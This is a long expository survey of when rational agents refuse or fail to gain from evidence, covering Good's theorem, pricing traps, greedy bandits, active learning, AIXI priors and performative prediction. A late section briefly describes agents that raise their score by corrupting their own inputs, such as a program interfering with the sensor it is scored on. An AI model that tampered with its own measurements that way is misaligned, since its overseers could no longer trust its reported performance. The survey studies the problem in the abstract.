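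Skyrms argues that the theorem still holds for causal decision theory. He defines a state as the facts outside the agent's influence that, together with its act, fix the chance of every result. The theorem then requires that, for a given act and state, a finding changes neither the value of a result nor its probability. The first condition means that the information is free. The second holds automatically if the states are described fully enough, because a finding can then only help the agent tell which state it is in.

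Schwarz thinks this repair is too quick and calls the formula for the value of looking a "hand-wavy shortcut". The formula weights each finding by its present probability, so it leaves out anything the agent would infer from its own decision to look. For example, an evidential agent that is sure it will decline the offer and take one box is nearly sure that the opaque box is full. The formula therefore gives looking a value of almost $1,001,000, although this agent would regard looking as a sign that the box is empty. Schwarz also offers two cases against the repaired theorem.

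In his rain case, the agent will take either a black box or a white one, and it may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she predicted that the agent would look, and $2 in the white box if she predicted that it would not. The other box is empty. The agent currently thinks each prediction equally likely, so it values the white box at $1 and the black box at $0.50. If it doesn't look, it takes the white box. If it looks, it becomes confident that the predictor foresaw this and takes the black box. A causal decision theorist should therefore refuse to look, because by its current beliefs looking would lead it to take the less valuable box, even though the weather is irrelevant to what the boxes contain.

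In Schwarz's other case, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes the agent would take if it had no evidence favouring either, and has put $1 in that one. Someone hands the agent a note that names the box with the dollar and is 90% likely to be right. Choosing without reading the note is worth $1, because whichever box the agent takes that way will contain the dollar. Reading the note is worth only $0.90. But the proof would use $0.50 as the value of choosing blind, because the agent doesn't know which box it is disposed to take, and each box, considered separately, looks worth $0.50. By that comparison, the agent should read the note.

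In the rain case, looking out of the window is a symptomatic act, meaning that it is evidence for a state it does not cause. *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory* (Maher, 1990) is the source of the term. Maher showed that such acts can lead causal decision theorists to reject free observations, but that this never happens to an agent that can control its future choices. In the rain case, an agent that could look and still take the white box would expect $1 by its present beliefs, the same as if it had not looked.

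In *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023) proposes a different remedy. The agent should assess each option by supposing that it has chosen it, and reject the option if some alternative then looks better. If the agent supposes that it has chosen to look out of the window, it expects the dollar to be in the black box, which it will take, so it has no reason for regret. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proves that, under plausible assumptions, this rule never forbids free evidence of this kind, but acknowledges that in some other decision problems it rejects every option.

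### When the agent cannot tell exactly what it has learned

The next failure doesn't require a predictor. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions. A glance tells the agent where the hand is to within one position. If it points at 52, the agent learns only that it is at 51, 52 or 53. Before deciding whether to look, the agent can buy two bets at 60 cents each. One pays $1 if the hand is at an odd number, and the other if it is at an even number.

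Without looking, the agent gives odd and even a probability of one half each. Either bet would lose 10 cents on average, so the agent buys neither. Suppose it looks and the hand is at 52. Two of the three remaining positions are odd, so its probability for odd rises to 2/3, and the bet on odd seems to offer an average profit of nearly 7 cents. The agent buys it and loses 60 cents. The same thing happens wherever the hand is, because both neighbours of an even position are odd and both neighbours of an odd position are even. The agent can work this out beforehand, so it should not look.

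The agent cannot correct itself after looking, because it cannot tell exactly what its evidence is. If it knew that its evidence was "51, 52 or 53", it could infer that the hand was at 52, the only position that produces this evidence. But for all the agent can tell, the hand is at 53 and its evidence is "52, 53 or 54". The possible findings overlap, so they do not form a partition, and Good's proof does not apply. Skyrms's condition of trust also fails, because on the supposition that the agent will later be two-thirds confident in odd, the hand is certainly at an even number.

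Ahmed and Salow consider the objection that people can always tell what their evidence is. They grant that this is a natural thought, but it conflicts with an equally natural description of what a glance reveals. They don't claim to settle the matter, but they argue that a supposed platitude about looking before you leap should not depend on a disputed claim about perception.

A second reply is that a glance would leave the agent most confident in the hand's true position. If it gave that position a probability of 0.8 and each neighbouring position 0.1, it would buy the winning bet, and looking would be a good idea. Ahmed and Salow show that being most confident in the true position isn't enough. If the agent gives each neighbour a probability of 0.3, it has 0.6 in the wrong kind of number, so bets priced at 55 cents produce the same sure loss. There is a price that produces this loss whenever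 the probability for each neighbour exceeds 0.25. The case therefore depends on how blurred the agent's vision is. It is blurred enough if the agent guesses the position correctly only one time in three and is never off by more than one.

### When the agent lacks exact probabilities or dislikes risk

Some philosophers hold that an agent with little evidence should not have exact probabilities, and that a set of probability functions represents its beliefs better. Bradley and Steele, who take this view, change the contents of the urns to show how it affects Good's theorem. Each urn again holds ten marbles, ten black and ten white in all, but the agent has no idea how the colors are divided between the urns. Before it learns which urn the coin selected, its probability for black is exactly one half, because any surplus of black marbles in one urn matches a shortage in the other. The bet is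 worth 1, as before.

If the agent learns that the urn is X, its probability for black ranges from 0 to 1, because that urn may hold anything from no black marbles to ten. The bet's expected value then ranges from −1 to 3. Learning that the urn is Y has the same effect. This widening is called dilation. How the agent responds depends on its rule for choosing with imprecise probabilities. Under one such rule, gamma-maximin, it chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. After learning either urn, it therefore declines the bet and gets 0, since the bet's lowest expected value is −1. If it isn't told the urn, it takes the bet, which has an expected value of 1. The agent would therefore pay any amount below 1 to avoid being told.

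Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule that excludes an option only if another is better according to every probability function in the set. After learning the urn, the agent may then either bet or decline, and it cannot predict which it will do. Under the probability function on which all the black marbles are in X, learning has an expected value of −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, depending on those later choices. Paying a small fee to stay ignorant is worth slightly less than 1, which falls within that range, so the agent may either pay to avoid the information or accept it. Bradley and Steele prove that accepting free evidence is always permissible under this rule, and they argue that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities does better. Someone who thinks it simply irrational to pay for ignorance could take this as a reason to reject imprecise probabilities, though Bradley and Steele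 regard rejecting them as a last resort.

Exact probabilities don't prevent the failure if the agent departs from expected utility in another way. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, gives an example with an agent that dislikes risk. It values a lottery by starting from the worst payoff and adding each step up to a better one, multiplied by the square of the chance of getting at least that much. It must choose between two lotteries:

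| | Chance 1/6 | Chance 1/3 | Chance 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lottery 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 |

This agent values lottery 1 at 0.28 and lottery 2 at 0.14, so it would choose lottery 1. Suppose it can find out beforehand whether the third column will come up. If it will, both lotteries pay 0 and the choice makes no difference. If it won't, the agent values lottery 2 at 1.22 and lottery 1 at 1.11, so it switches to lottery 2. Getting the information would therefore have the same result as choosing lottery 2, which the agent now likes less, so it prefers not to know. An agent that maximised the average payoff would choose lottery 2 with or without the information and would have no such reason to refuse it.

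### When the later self has other aims

Good's proof also assumes the agent will want the same things after looking as it does before. People who overvalue immediate pleasures do not meet this condition. Suppose someone will be offered a cake tomorrow. Eating it brings a pleasure of 4 at once and a harm the day after that is equally likely to be 6 or 14. This person counts anything in the future at half its value. Today the pleasure and the harm are both in the future, so both are halved, and eating the cake looks like a mistake whichever harm it causes. Tomorrow only the harm will be halved.

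If the person doesn't learn the harm, tomorrow they will compare 4 with 5, half the expected harm of 10, and leave the cake alone. If they learn that the harm is 6, they will compare 4 with 3 and eat it. Judged today, eating it is a net loss of 2, ignoring the halving that applies to both sides. This loss occurs half the time, so the information is worth −1, and the person should refuse it today even though it is free and accurate.

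The refusal depends on the size of the harms. If the smaller harm were 3 instead of 6, an ignorant person would still leave the cake alone, because half the average harm would be 4.25, which would still outweigh the benefit of eating it. An informed person would eat it only when the harm was 3, and today's self approves of that, so the information would be worth having.

Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, analyse a longer version of this problem. Their agent repeatedly decides whether to consume something that affects its future welfare by an unknown amount, and it can sample evidence about the effect for free. It cannot bind its later selves, so it treats the problem as a game against them. Carrillo and Mariotti show that at some beliefs the agent may stop sampling and act on what it already knows, which leaves all of its successive selves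 better off than complete learning would. Brocas and Carrillo (2000), reviewing this line of work, add that strategic ignorance should systematically bias how people perceive their own payoffs.

People can also use ignorance to remove a restraint on their behavior, rather than to supply one as in Carrillo and Mariotti's model. *Strategic self-ignorance* reports an experiment with restaurant-style meals in which 58% of subjects ignored free information about calories, which led those at risk to eat significantly more. In the paper's model, people ignore the information to avoid guilt, so what they know affects how much they enjoy the meal, as with the crime novel.

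### What a plan made in advance can and cannot fix

Ahmed and Salow propose to replace Good's theorem with a weaker rule that they call Conditionality. Under this rule, a rational agent makes its act depend on the true answer to any question whenever it can do so freely. Suppose an agent is about to bet on heads or tails and can make its bet depend on whether it rains tomorrow. It now has four options: bet on heads either way, bet on tails either way, bet on heads if it rains and tails if it doesn't, or the reverse. The first two are the options it already had, so the best of the four can't be worse than the best of those two. This is true for any agent with a consistent ranking of its options, however it feels about risk.

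The agent does not have to learn anything to follow this rule. It could program a computer to read the unmarked clock exactly and buy the winning bet, which would earn it 40 cents every time. Looking at the clock for itself doesn't have this effect, because the glance does not completely answer a question. In the lottery case the glance would, but the agent would then choose differently than it would have planned. Good's theorem follows from Conditionality when neither obstacle is present.

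Ye objects that the rule is too weak. If trivial questions count, such as which way a two-headed coin will land, even an agent that decides immediately has made its act depend on the answer to a question. Ye's own principle is that a more informative experiment is always at least as good as a less informative one for an agent that is sure to follow the plan that looked best beforehand. Such an agent can profit from looking at an unmarked clock. In Ye's version, the clock has four positions, a glance rules out only the one opposite the hand, and the agent misreads its evidence 20% of the time. If the agent plans to take whichever bet its evidence will seem to oppose, it gains 20 cents on average. Decision theorists disagree about whether a rational agent should stick to a plan it no longer likes, and Ye's principle does not settle this.

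Most of the failures disappear for an agent that can commit to its later choices in advance. It can look into Newcomb's opaque box and still take only that box, or learn which urn it faces and still place the bet. It can also keep to the first lottery, or leave the cake alone when the harm turns out to be 6. In each case, looking is then at least as good as not looking by the agent's present standards. An agent without that control still has reason to refuse, though Bradley and Steele's permissive rule never obliges it to. The evidential decision theorist's refusal may reflect either a limit on Good's theorem or a fault in evidential decision theory. The clock case also assumes that an agent can have evidence without being able to tell exactly what that evidence is. No plan would help the reader of the crime novel, because the summary would spoil the surprise even if the reader committed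 to reading the book.

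## How a learner gets stuck with false beliefs

Some agents in the last section had a reason to refuse evidence. An agent that would accept any evidence can also stop learning, because the actions it thinks are best no longer produce new evidence. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule every time, but they settle before it finds the truth. Economists call this incomplete learning, and pricing is the clearest example.

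### A seller who charges the one price that teaches nothing

A seller offers a product to one customer after another and can change the price each time. Each customer buys or leaves. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, suppose the seller knows that the demand curve, which gives the chance of a sale at price p, is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. Prices must lie between 0.5 and 1.5, and the product costs nothing to make. If the first curve is true, the best price is 0.78, which earns 0.544 per customer on average. If the second is true, the best price is 1.33, which earns 0.533.

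The curves cross at a price of 1, where both give a 0.5 chance of a sale. By Bayes' rule, the seller's belief therefore stays the same whether or not a sale occurs at that price.

Let q be the probability the seller gives to the second curve. A myopic seller charges the price with the highest expected profit from the next customer, which is

φ(q) = (1.4 − 0.6q) ÷ (1.8 − 1.2q)

This equals 1 when q is 2/3. A myopic seller with that belief charges 1, learns nothing, and so keeps charging 1 forever. It earns 0.5 per customer, less than the best price would earn under either curve.

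This matters mainly because sellers who start with other beliefs also drift to 2/3. Starting from q = 0.5, the seller charges 0.917. At that price, the chance of a sale is 0.575 under the first curve and 0.525 under the second. A sale lowers q to 0.477 and a refusal raises it to 0.528. As q climbs towards 2/3, the price approaches 1 and the curves' predictions get closer together, so each customer's decision changes q less. Harrison and colleagues prove that when both curves are straight lines, q can approach 2/3 but never cross it.

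### How often the seller gets stuck

The exact probabilities follow from how the seller updates its beliefs. Under Bayes' rule, the average of its possible next beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, equals its present belief. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. A martingale that stays between fixed bounds converges to a limit, and the average of its possible limits, weighted in the same way, equals its starting value.

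From q = 0.5 only two limits are possible. The belief can fall to 0, which means the seller has become certain of the first curve, or it can settle at 2/3. At any other belief below 2/3 the seller's price is informative, so the belief keeps moving. Let x be the probability, judged at the start, that it settles at 2/3. Then

x × 2/3 + (1 − x) × 0 = 0.5, so x = 0.75

If the second curve is true, the seller's belief in it cannot fall to 0, because a Bayesian who starts with some belief in the truth never becomes certain that it is false. The seller therefore gets stuck with probability 1. The second curve is true with probability 0.5, so these cases account for 0.5 of the 0.75 probability of getting stuck. The other 0.25 must come from cases where the first curve is true. Those cases also have probability 0.5, so the seller gets stuck in half of them.

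The stuck seller's arithmetic is correct. Among all sellers who end up with a belief of 2/3, the second curve is true for 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or two thirds, of them. Their belief is therefore perfectly calibrated, but it will never improve.

### The loss, and a cheap repair

A seller who charges 1 gives up 8% of the best achievable profit if the first curve is true and 6% if the second is. In 10,000 simulated runs, Harrison and colleagues found that the myopic seller had lost the equivalent of the expected profit from 14.5 customers after serving 250, and from 27.4 after serving 500. The loss keeps growing by about five customers' profit for every hundred served.

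With some pairs of demand curves, a myopic seller doesn't get stuck. In a second example, where the curves are S-shaped, the myopic price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the belief passes 0.54. The curves cross at 0.95, which is the uninformative price. Because 0.95 falls inside the jump, the seller never charges it, and its loss levels off at the profit from about four customers.

The first seller can avoid getting stuck by keeping its price away from the crossing point. If it never charges a price within 0.2 of 1, its loss levels off at the profit from about seven customers. It loses less if it experiments only when it is at risk of getting stuck. In the best version that Harrison and colleagues tested, the seller charges 0.5 whenever its belief is within 0.3 of 2/3, and the myopic price otherwise. At a price of 0.5, a customer refuses with probability 0.05 under the first curve and 0.35 under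 the second, so a single refusal raises q from 0.5 to 0.875. After 2,000 customers, this seller had lost the profit from 4.1 of them, whereas the unmodified seller would have lost the profit from about 105 at the rate above.

Real sellers rarely know that demand follows one of two curves. Keskin and Zeevi (2014), in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, consider a seller who knows only that demand is a straight line. A common method is to fit a line to past sales, charge the best price for that line, and repeat. A seller using this method can also get stuck if the prices bunch together, because it learns demand near one price but little about the slope. Deliberately varying prices can keep the worst-case loss over T periods to the order of √T, the lowest rate possible. If the seller already knows average demand at a price it has charged for years, it has only the slope left to learn,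 and the lowest possible rate falls to log T.

Experiments can also give others a reason to mislead the learner. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* points out that repeat customers may refuse a price they would otherwise accept, to make the seller think they are very sensitive to price.

### Why looking ahead may not be enough

A myopic seller puts no weight on later profits, but a seller that plans ahead can fail too if it discounts them. In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild showed that such a seller, planning over an endless future and choosing among a few fixed prices, may settle permanently on the wrong one even though it follows the best possible policy.

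Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, and each success is worth 1. The first is known to succeed half the time. The second is either good, succeeding 75% of the time, or bad, succeeding 25% of the time, and the agent thinks these are equally likely. Each success with the second option triples the odds that it is good, and each failure divides them by three. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to try the second option until failures outnumber successes by two, then switch permanently to the first. At that point the second option has only a 10% chance of being good, which is too low to justify the expected loss from another trial. But even if the option is good, its failures will at some point outnumber its successes by two with probability 1/9, so an agent that plans perfectly still abandons a good option about 11% of the time. More patience makes this mistake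 rarer but does not eliminate it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent waits until failures lead by four, and the probability of abandoning a good option falls to 1/81.

In 2000, Monica Brezzi and Tze Leung Lai extended Rothschild's result to discounted bandit problems in general. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) stresses that the result depends on discounting, since F. P. Kelly proved in 1981 that the undiscounted form of the Gittins index rule leads to complete learning.

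Rothschild's seller must switch to a quite different price to learn anything. Andrew McLennan showed in 1984, with two straight demand curves like those above, that a seller can get stuck even if it can charge any price and so learn a little by changing its price a little. Near the crossing point, a small change in price reduces profit in proportion to the square of the change. The expected benefit of the information is proportional to the same square, because the two curves' predictions differ so little there. Making the experiment smaller therefore doesn't increase its benefit relative to the lost profit, and a seller that discounts future profits heavily enough will not run it.

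Loertscher and McLennan (2020) show in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* that such traps persist for small positive discount factors in a much wider class of problems, with any finite number of hypotheses. In McLennan's example, however, a very patient seller's best price jumps from one side of the crossing point to the other, as the myopic price did with the S-shaped curves.

In these wider problems, the belief may end up at the critical point even if it is able to cross it. Suppose one of two possible observations would halve the distance between the belief and the critical point, and the other would increase it by half. After one of each, the distance is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 times what it was. Moves toward and away from the critical point by the same proportion do not cancel, because as the belief gets closer, the agent's actions become less informative and the belief moves less next time.

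Loertscher and McLennan argue that actions that reveal nothing arise naturally when each observation is a yes or a no, as with a sale. With richer observations, several hypotheses would have to agree on the probability of every outcome, which would normally be a coincidence. But repeating an action for long enough can also produce this agreement. If the law has fixed a price for many years, the seller has already ruled out every demand curve that doesn't match sales at that price. The remaining curves all predict the same sales at that price, so charging it reveals nothing more about demand.

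A seller can learn incompletely without losing money. *The ignorant monopolist redux* finds that pricing strategies designed to maximise discounted profit converge so quickly that the seller learns about demand only near the price it settles on. A seller who has found the best price does not need to know what would happen at others. The seller in Harrison and colleagues' example is worse off because the only price at which it knows demand is not the best price under either demand curve.

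### When a greedy algorithm fails

In machine learning, an algorithm is greedy if it always takes the option that its data so far favour. Suppose one option succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. The algorithm tries each once and from then on picks whichever has the higher average. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better option fails its only trial and the other succeeds. The better option's average is then 0, the other's can never fall that low, and the algorithm never goes back. (Psychologists know a similar pattern in people as the hot stove effect.)

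Greedy algorithms don't always fail, because trying one option may reveal something about the rest. For example, if two options' average rewards are known to add up to 1, learning one average reveals the other. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) work out exactly when a greedy algorithm succeeds. Their algorithm has a finite list of reward functions, including the true one, and each function gives the average reward of every option. Each round, the algorithm finds the function that best fits its data and takes the option with the highest average reward under that function.

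Whether a learner gets stuck depends on whether the list contains a decoy, a function that ranks an inferior option highest but gives the correct average reward for that option. An algorithm that comes to believe a decoy chooses that option and gets the reward it expected, so it has no reason to change its belief. If the list contains no decoy for the true function, the problem is self-identifiable, meaning that the true average reward of any inferior option is enough to show that the option is inferior.

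In the pricing example, whether a greedy algorithm can get stuck depends on which demand curves it considers. With only the two original curves, there is no decoy. The algorithm would charge 0.78 or 1.33, depending on which curve fitted better, and it would discover a mistake because the curves make different predictions at both prices. The myopic Bayesian seller gets stuck on the same two curves because it averages them and charges a price between 0.78 and 1.33. Adding a third possible curve, 1 − 0.5p, creates a decoy for both of the others, because its best price is 1 and all three curves predict a sale half the time at that price. If the early sales happen to fit the third curve best, the greedy algorithm charges 1 from then on, and no later sale can change the curves' ranking.

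Slivkins and colleagues measure failure by regret, the reward an algorithm loses compared with always taking the best option. If the problem is self-identifiable, the greedy algorithm's expected regret grows at most with the logarithm of the number of rounds, whatever data it starts with. If there is a decoy and the algorithm starts with one sample of each option, it has a positive probability of choosing the decoy's best option forever, so its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The proof shows that the algorithm gets stuck if the first samples of the other options are close to what the decoy predicts and the observed average reward of the decoy's best option then stays close to its true average. Both can happen together, though the probability may be very small.

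The greedy algorithm succeeds on self-identifiable problems, but so does any algorithm that stops taking options it has confidently identified as inferior. Slivkins and colleagues also find that the greedy algorithm fails on almost all instances of several standard problems, including those where reward is a linear function of an option's features. It is more likely to succeed when it sees information about each customer before choosing. If customers differ enough and reward depends linearly on their features, serving them produces varied data without the algorithm needing to experiment.

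Learning can also fail when the people using a system each explore a little for their own benefit. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, model a stream of users who each make a few choices between two options, see everything their predecessors experienced, and plan their own choices perfectly. A user may therefore try an uncertain option early on in order to choose better later. Trying an option takes a little effort, and users can skip a turn. For any fixed number of choices per user, there is a positive probability that users give up on the better option after finitely many trials, and the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of users. This holds whether users care about their total reward, their best result or their worst. Each user explores only as far as it helps that user, and once the evidence against an option is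 strong enough, a user has too few choices left to make trying it again worthwhile.

### Greed over a short horizon

A loss that grows for ever matters less to someone who will stop after a thousand rounds. An algorithm that keeps exploring also pays for it throughout. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, ask whether it might be better to accept a small chance of getting stuck. They study a modified greedy algorithm that always takes the option with the highest score

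(S + α) ÷ (N + β)

where S is the option's number of successes and N its number of trials. With α = β = 0 this is ordinary greed. Positive values give every option an imaginary good record to begin with. If α and β are both 5, an option that fails its first trial scores 5/6 instead of 0, so it gets another chance as soon as its rival's score drops below that.

Larger values of α make the algorithm slower to give up on bad options, and the resulting loss grows roughly in proportion to α. They also exponentially reduce the probability that it abandons the best option for good. Zhou and colleagues use these two effects to choose α and β for a given number of rounds. In a simulation with two options and 1,200 rounds, the adjusted algorithm had an average regret of 4.11, compared with 4.75 for the best of 13 standard methods and 6.04 for Thompson sampling, a popular way of exploring at random.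 The greedy algorithm without the adjustment had an average regret of 42.5.

Ordinary greed is the best setting only over very short horizons. Zhou and colleagues' approximate formula puts the limit at 24 rounds when the options succeed 60% and 50% of the time. For any fixed α and β, the adjusted algorithm can also get stuck, and over a long enough run it would do worse than a method that never stops exploring.

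### The controller that turns itself off

The cautious controller described earlier can also lose the ability to learn. Suppose each reading equals b times the controller's input u, plus noise with variance 1, and the controller wants the reading to hit a target w. It has an estimate b̂ of the unknown b, with variance P. Its expected squared error is (b̂u − w)² + Pu² + 1, and the input that minimises this is

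u = [b̂² ÷ (b̂² + P)] × (w ÷ b̂)

The last factor is the input that would be right if the estimate were exact. The factor in square brackets lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the input as P grows. *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (Ritschel, 2025) gives a more general formula that also allows for past readings and inputs.

When b̂ and w both equal 1, a controller that is sure of b uses an input of 1. The input drops to 0.5 when P = 1 and to 0.2 when P = 4. After the reading, the variance of the controller's estimate falls from P to P ÷ (1 + Pu²), where u is the input. When P = 4, an input of 1 would reduce the variance to 0.8, but the cautious input of 0.2 reduces it only to 3.45.

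If b is constant, the controller still learns, but slowly. The problem is more serious when b drifts. Suppose the drift adds 1 to the variance between readings and, for simplicity, that the estimate stays at 1. The table compares the cautious controller with one that ignores its uncertainty and always uses an input of 1.

| Reading | Cautious controller's input | Its variance before the reading | Variance with an input of 1 |
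|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 1.80 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 2.46 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 3.04 | 1.62 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 3.57 | 1.62 |

A reading taken under cautious control reduces the variance by P² ÷ (P² + 3P + 1). This is always less than 1, so it never fully offsets the drift. The controller's uncertainty keeps growing and its input keeps shrinking, which engineers call the turn-off phenomenon. Ritschel concludes that cautious control suits systems whose parameters are constant or nearly so, and is unsuitable for time-varying systems in general. Two remedies are to set a minimum size for the input or to add a small test signal to it. Both make the controller probe even when its calculated input is close to zero.

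### Choosing which examples to label

In the cases so far, the agent learned as a by-product of trying to earn something. In active learning, a program is designed only to learn, and it chooses its own data so that it can learn efficiently. For example, it might choose which documents people label when there are thousands of unlabelled ones and only enough money to label a few hundred. Such a program can still end up with false beliefs.

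The simplest method, uncertainty sampling, asks for the label that the program is least able to predict. This confuses two kinds of uncertainty. Applied to the two demand curves with an even prior, it would choose a price of 1, where a sale is a coin toss, and would learn nothing from the result. In 1992 the physicist David MacKay set out a better criterion, expected information gain, which is the amount by which an observation should reduce uncertainty about the hypotheses themselves:

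gain(x) = H(y | x) − average over hypotheses h of H(y | x, h)

H is entropy in bits, and y is the result of observation x. Subtracting the second term removes the uncertainty about y that would remain even if the true hypothesis were known. At a price of 1, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. The gain is 0.0018 bits at the myopic price of 0.917 and 0.11 bits at a price of 0.5, about sixty times as much.

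MacKay warned that his criteria assume the truth is among the hypotheses, and thought this might be their main weakness. The computer scientist Sanjoy Dasgupta has shown how active learning can go wrong when it isn't, using items arranged along a line. Here is a version with simple numbers. The program must pick a boundary and label everything to the left negative and everything to the right positive. The items form four clusters:

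| Position | Share of items | True label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | negative |
| 2 | 7% | positive |
| 5 | 3% | negative |
| 10 | 45% | positive |

The best boundary lies between 0 and 2 and mislabels only the 3% of items at position 5. Suppose the program begins with five random labels. More than half the time, all five come from the two large clusters, with at least one from each, so the program puts its boundary halfway between them, at 5. It then requests labels for the items nearest the boundary, which are negative, and moves the boundary to 7.5. The nearest items are now those at 5 and 10, and their labels are all consistent with this boundary. As long as some of them remain unlabelled, the program never requests labels for the cluster at 2. It mislabels 7% of all items, more than twice as many as necessary, but makes no errors on the items whose labels it has collected.

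Reweighting can correct this kind of bias if the program chooses its queries partly at random. If an item was four times as likely to be picked as in a random draw, the program counts it as a quarter of an item. In 2021, Sebastian Farquhar, Yarin Gal and Tom Rainforth worked out the weights needed when the program picks items one after another from a shrinking pool. With these weights, the average error on the chosen items is an unbiased estimate of the error on the whole pool, provided every remaining item has some chance of being picked. Reweighting could not help the program above, because it has no data from the cluster at 2.

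Farquhar and colleagues also found that correcting the bias doesn't always help. The correction improved simple models such as linear regression. But large neural networks trained on few examples tend to fit them too closely, which makes their errors look smaller than they are. Active learning has the opposite effect because it picks unusually hard examples, so removing only that bias could make the network worse.

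### Priors that stop an ideal agent exploring

All these learners are limited in the hypotheses they consider or in how they plan. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run, has neither limit. Its prior gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could generate, with more for those with shorter programs, and it plans perfectly. But the length of a program, and therefore the prior, depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an unfortunate choice of language can stop AIXI from exploring altogether.

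Their construction works for any habit that a computer program could describe, provided the agent expects the habit to keep earning more than some small minimum. Suppose lifetime reward runs from 0 to 1 and the habit earns 0.5. We can choose a programming language in which one particular environment has a very short program, so that the prior gives it a probability of 0.6. This environment behaves exactly like the real one while the agent keeps to its habit, but pays nothing once the agent departs from it. Departing is worth at most 0.4, so the agent never does. The two environments produce the same observations until the agent departs, so the probability stays at 0.6. An agent that gives the truth some probability from the start, updates correctly and plans perfectly may therefore keep a poor habit forever to avoid a punishment that doesn't exist.

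Designers could instead require an agent to keep exploring until its performance approaches the best possible in whatever environment it faces. Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter proved that this is dangerous. However much the agent has observed, some environment consistent with those observations gives lasting high reward for an action the agent has been avoiding. The agent must eventually try that action to guarantee success in that environment too. The same reasoning applies to every action it avoids, including any that would destroy it. Assuming, roughly, that the agent is not already doing almost as well as any environment allows, they show that it is certain to end up destroyed or incapacitated.

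Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that explores by handing control to a mentor, more often when it expects to learn more. It has the weaker guarantee that its performance will approach or exceed the mentor's. In a simple simulated environment with mistakes that could not be undone, it outperformed both its mentor and agents designed to explore everything.

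## Agents with a reason to change or corrupt their own inputs

Unlike the seller stuck at a price of 1, which gained nothing from its ignorance, some agents gain when their behaviour changes what they later observe. An agent can raise its score by changing the world it observes, as when a forecaster scored on accuracy makes people easier to predict. It can also raise its score by corrupting its own view of the world, as when a program interferes with the sensor its score depends on.

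### Predictions that change what they predict

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because an authoritative forecast would change the events it predicted. Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, answered him in 1954. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain their argument using a square with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side. If the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, its curve runs unbroken from the left edge to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal, where the forecast matches the outcome even after people have reacted to it. The argument doesn't show how to find such a forecast, or whether a different one would have had smaller errors.

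In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt brought the problem into machine learning. In their framework, a model with adjustable numbers θ makes a prediction for each person, and a distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of data that results from deploying that model. Write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of model θ on data drawn from D. The performative risk of a model is its loss on the data it brings about:

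PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on D(θ), the data that results from using θ. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that would result from using that model.

A small example separates the two. Each person has a known trait x, equal to +1 or −1, and will either say yes or no to an offer. The model predicts a yes with probability 1/2 + tx, where t is its one adjustable number. The true probability is 1/2 + (m + et)x, so m measures how much the trait matters by itself and e measures how far people follow the prediction. They behave like biased coins whose bias depends on the forecast. Under squared loss,

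PR(t) = (m + et − t)² + [1/4 − (m + et)²]

The first term is the squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities. The bracket is the randomness of the coin itself, which is greatest when yes and no are equally likely. Retraining on current data closes the gap and treats the randomness as given, so it settles where t = m + et, at t = m/(1 − e). But the whole expression is smallest at t = m/(1 − 2e), provided e is below 1/2. With m = 0.1 and e = 0.2, the figures for people with x = +1 are:

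| | t | Predicted probability | True probability | Squared gap | Randomness | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.2344 | 0.2344 |
| Optimal | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.633 | 0.0011 | 0.2322 | 0.2333 |

The optimal model's predictions are exaggerated and so slightly wrong, but they push people further from even odds. This makes outcomes less random, which lowers the loss by more than the errors raise it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's distinction between learning and steering separates the two effects exactly. On the data that the stable model brought about, the optimal model would have a loss of 0.2361, which is 0.0017 worse than the stable model's. Steering the population then lowers the optimal model's loss by 0.0028.

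*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns against equating performative prediction with Goodhart's law, which concerns measures that stop being useful once people aim at them. Performative prediction doesn't require such manipulation. For example, drivers who follow a traffic forecast can change the traffic when they are only trying to get home.

### When retraining settles down

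Starting from t = 0, retraining in the example gives t = 0.1, then 0.12, then 0.124. Each round multiplies the distance from 0.125 by e, so the process converges whenever e lies between −1 and 1. The general theorem has the same form. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

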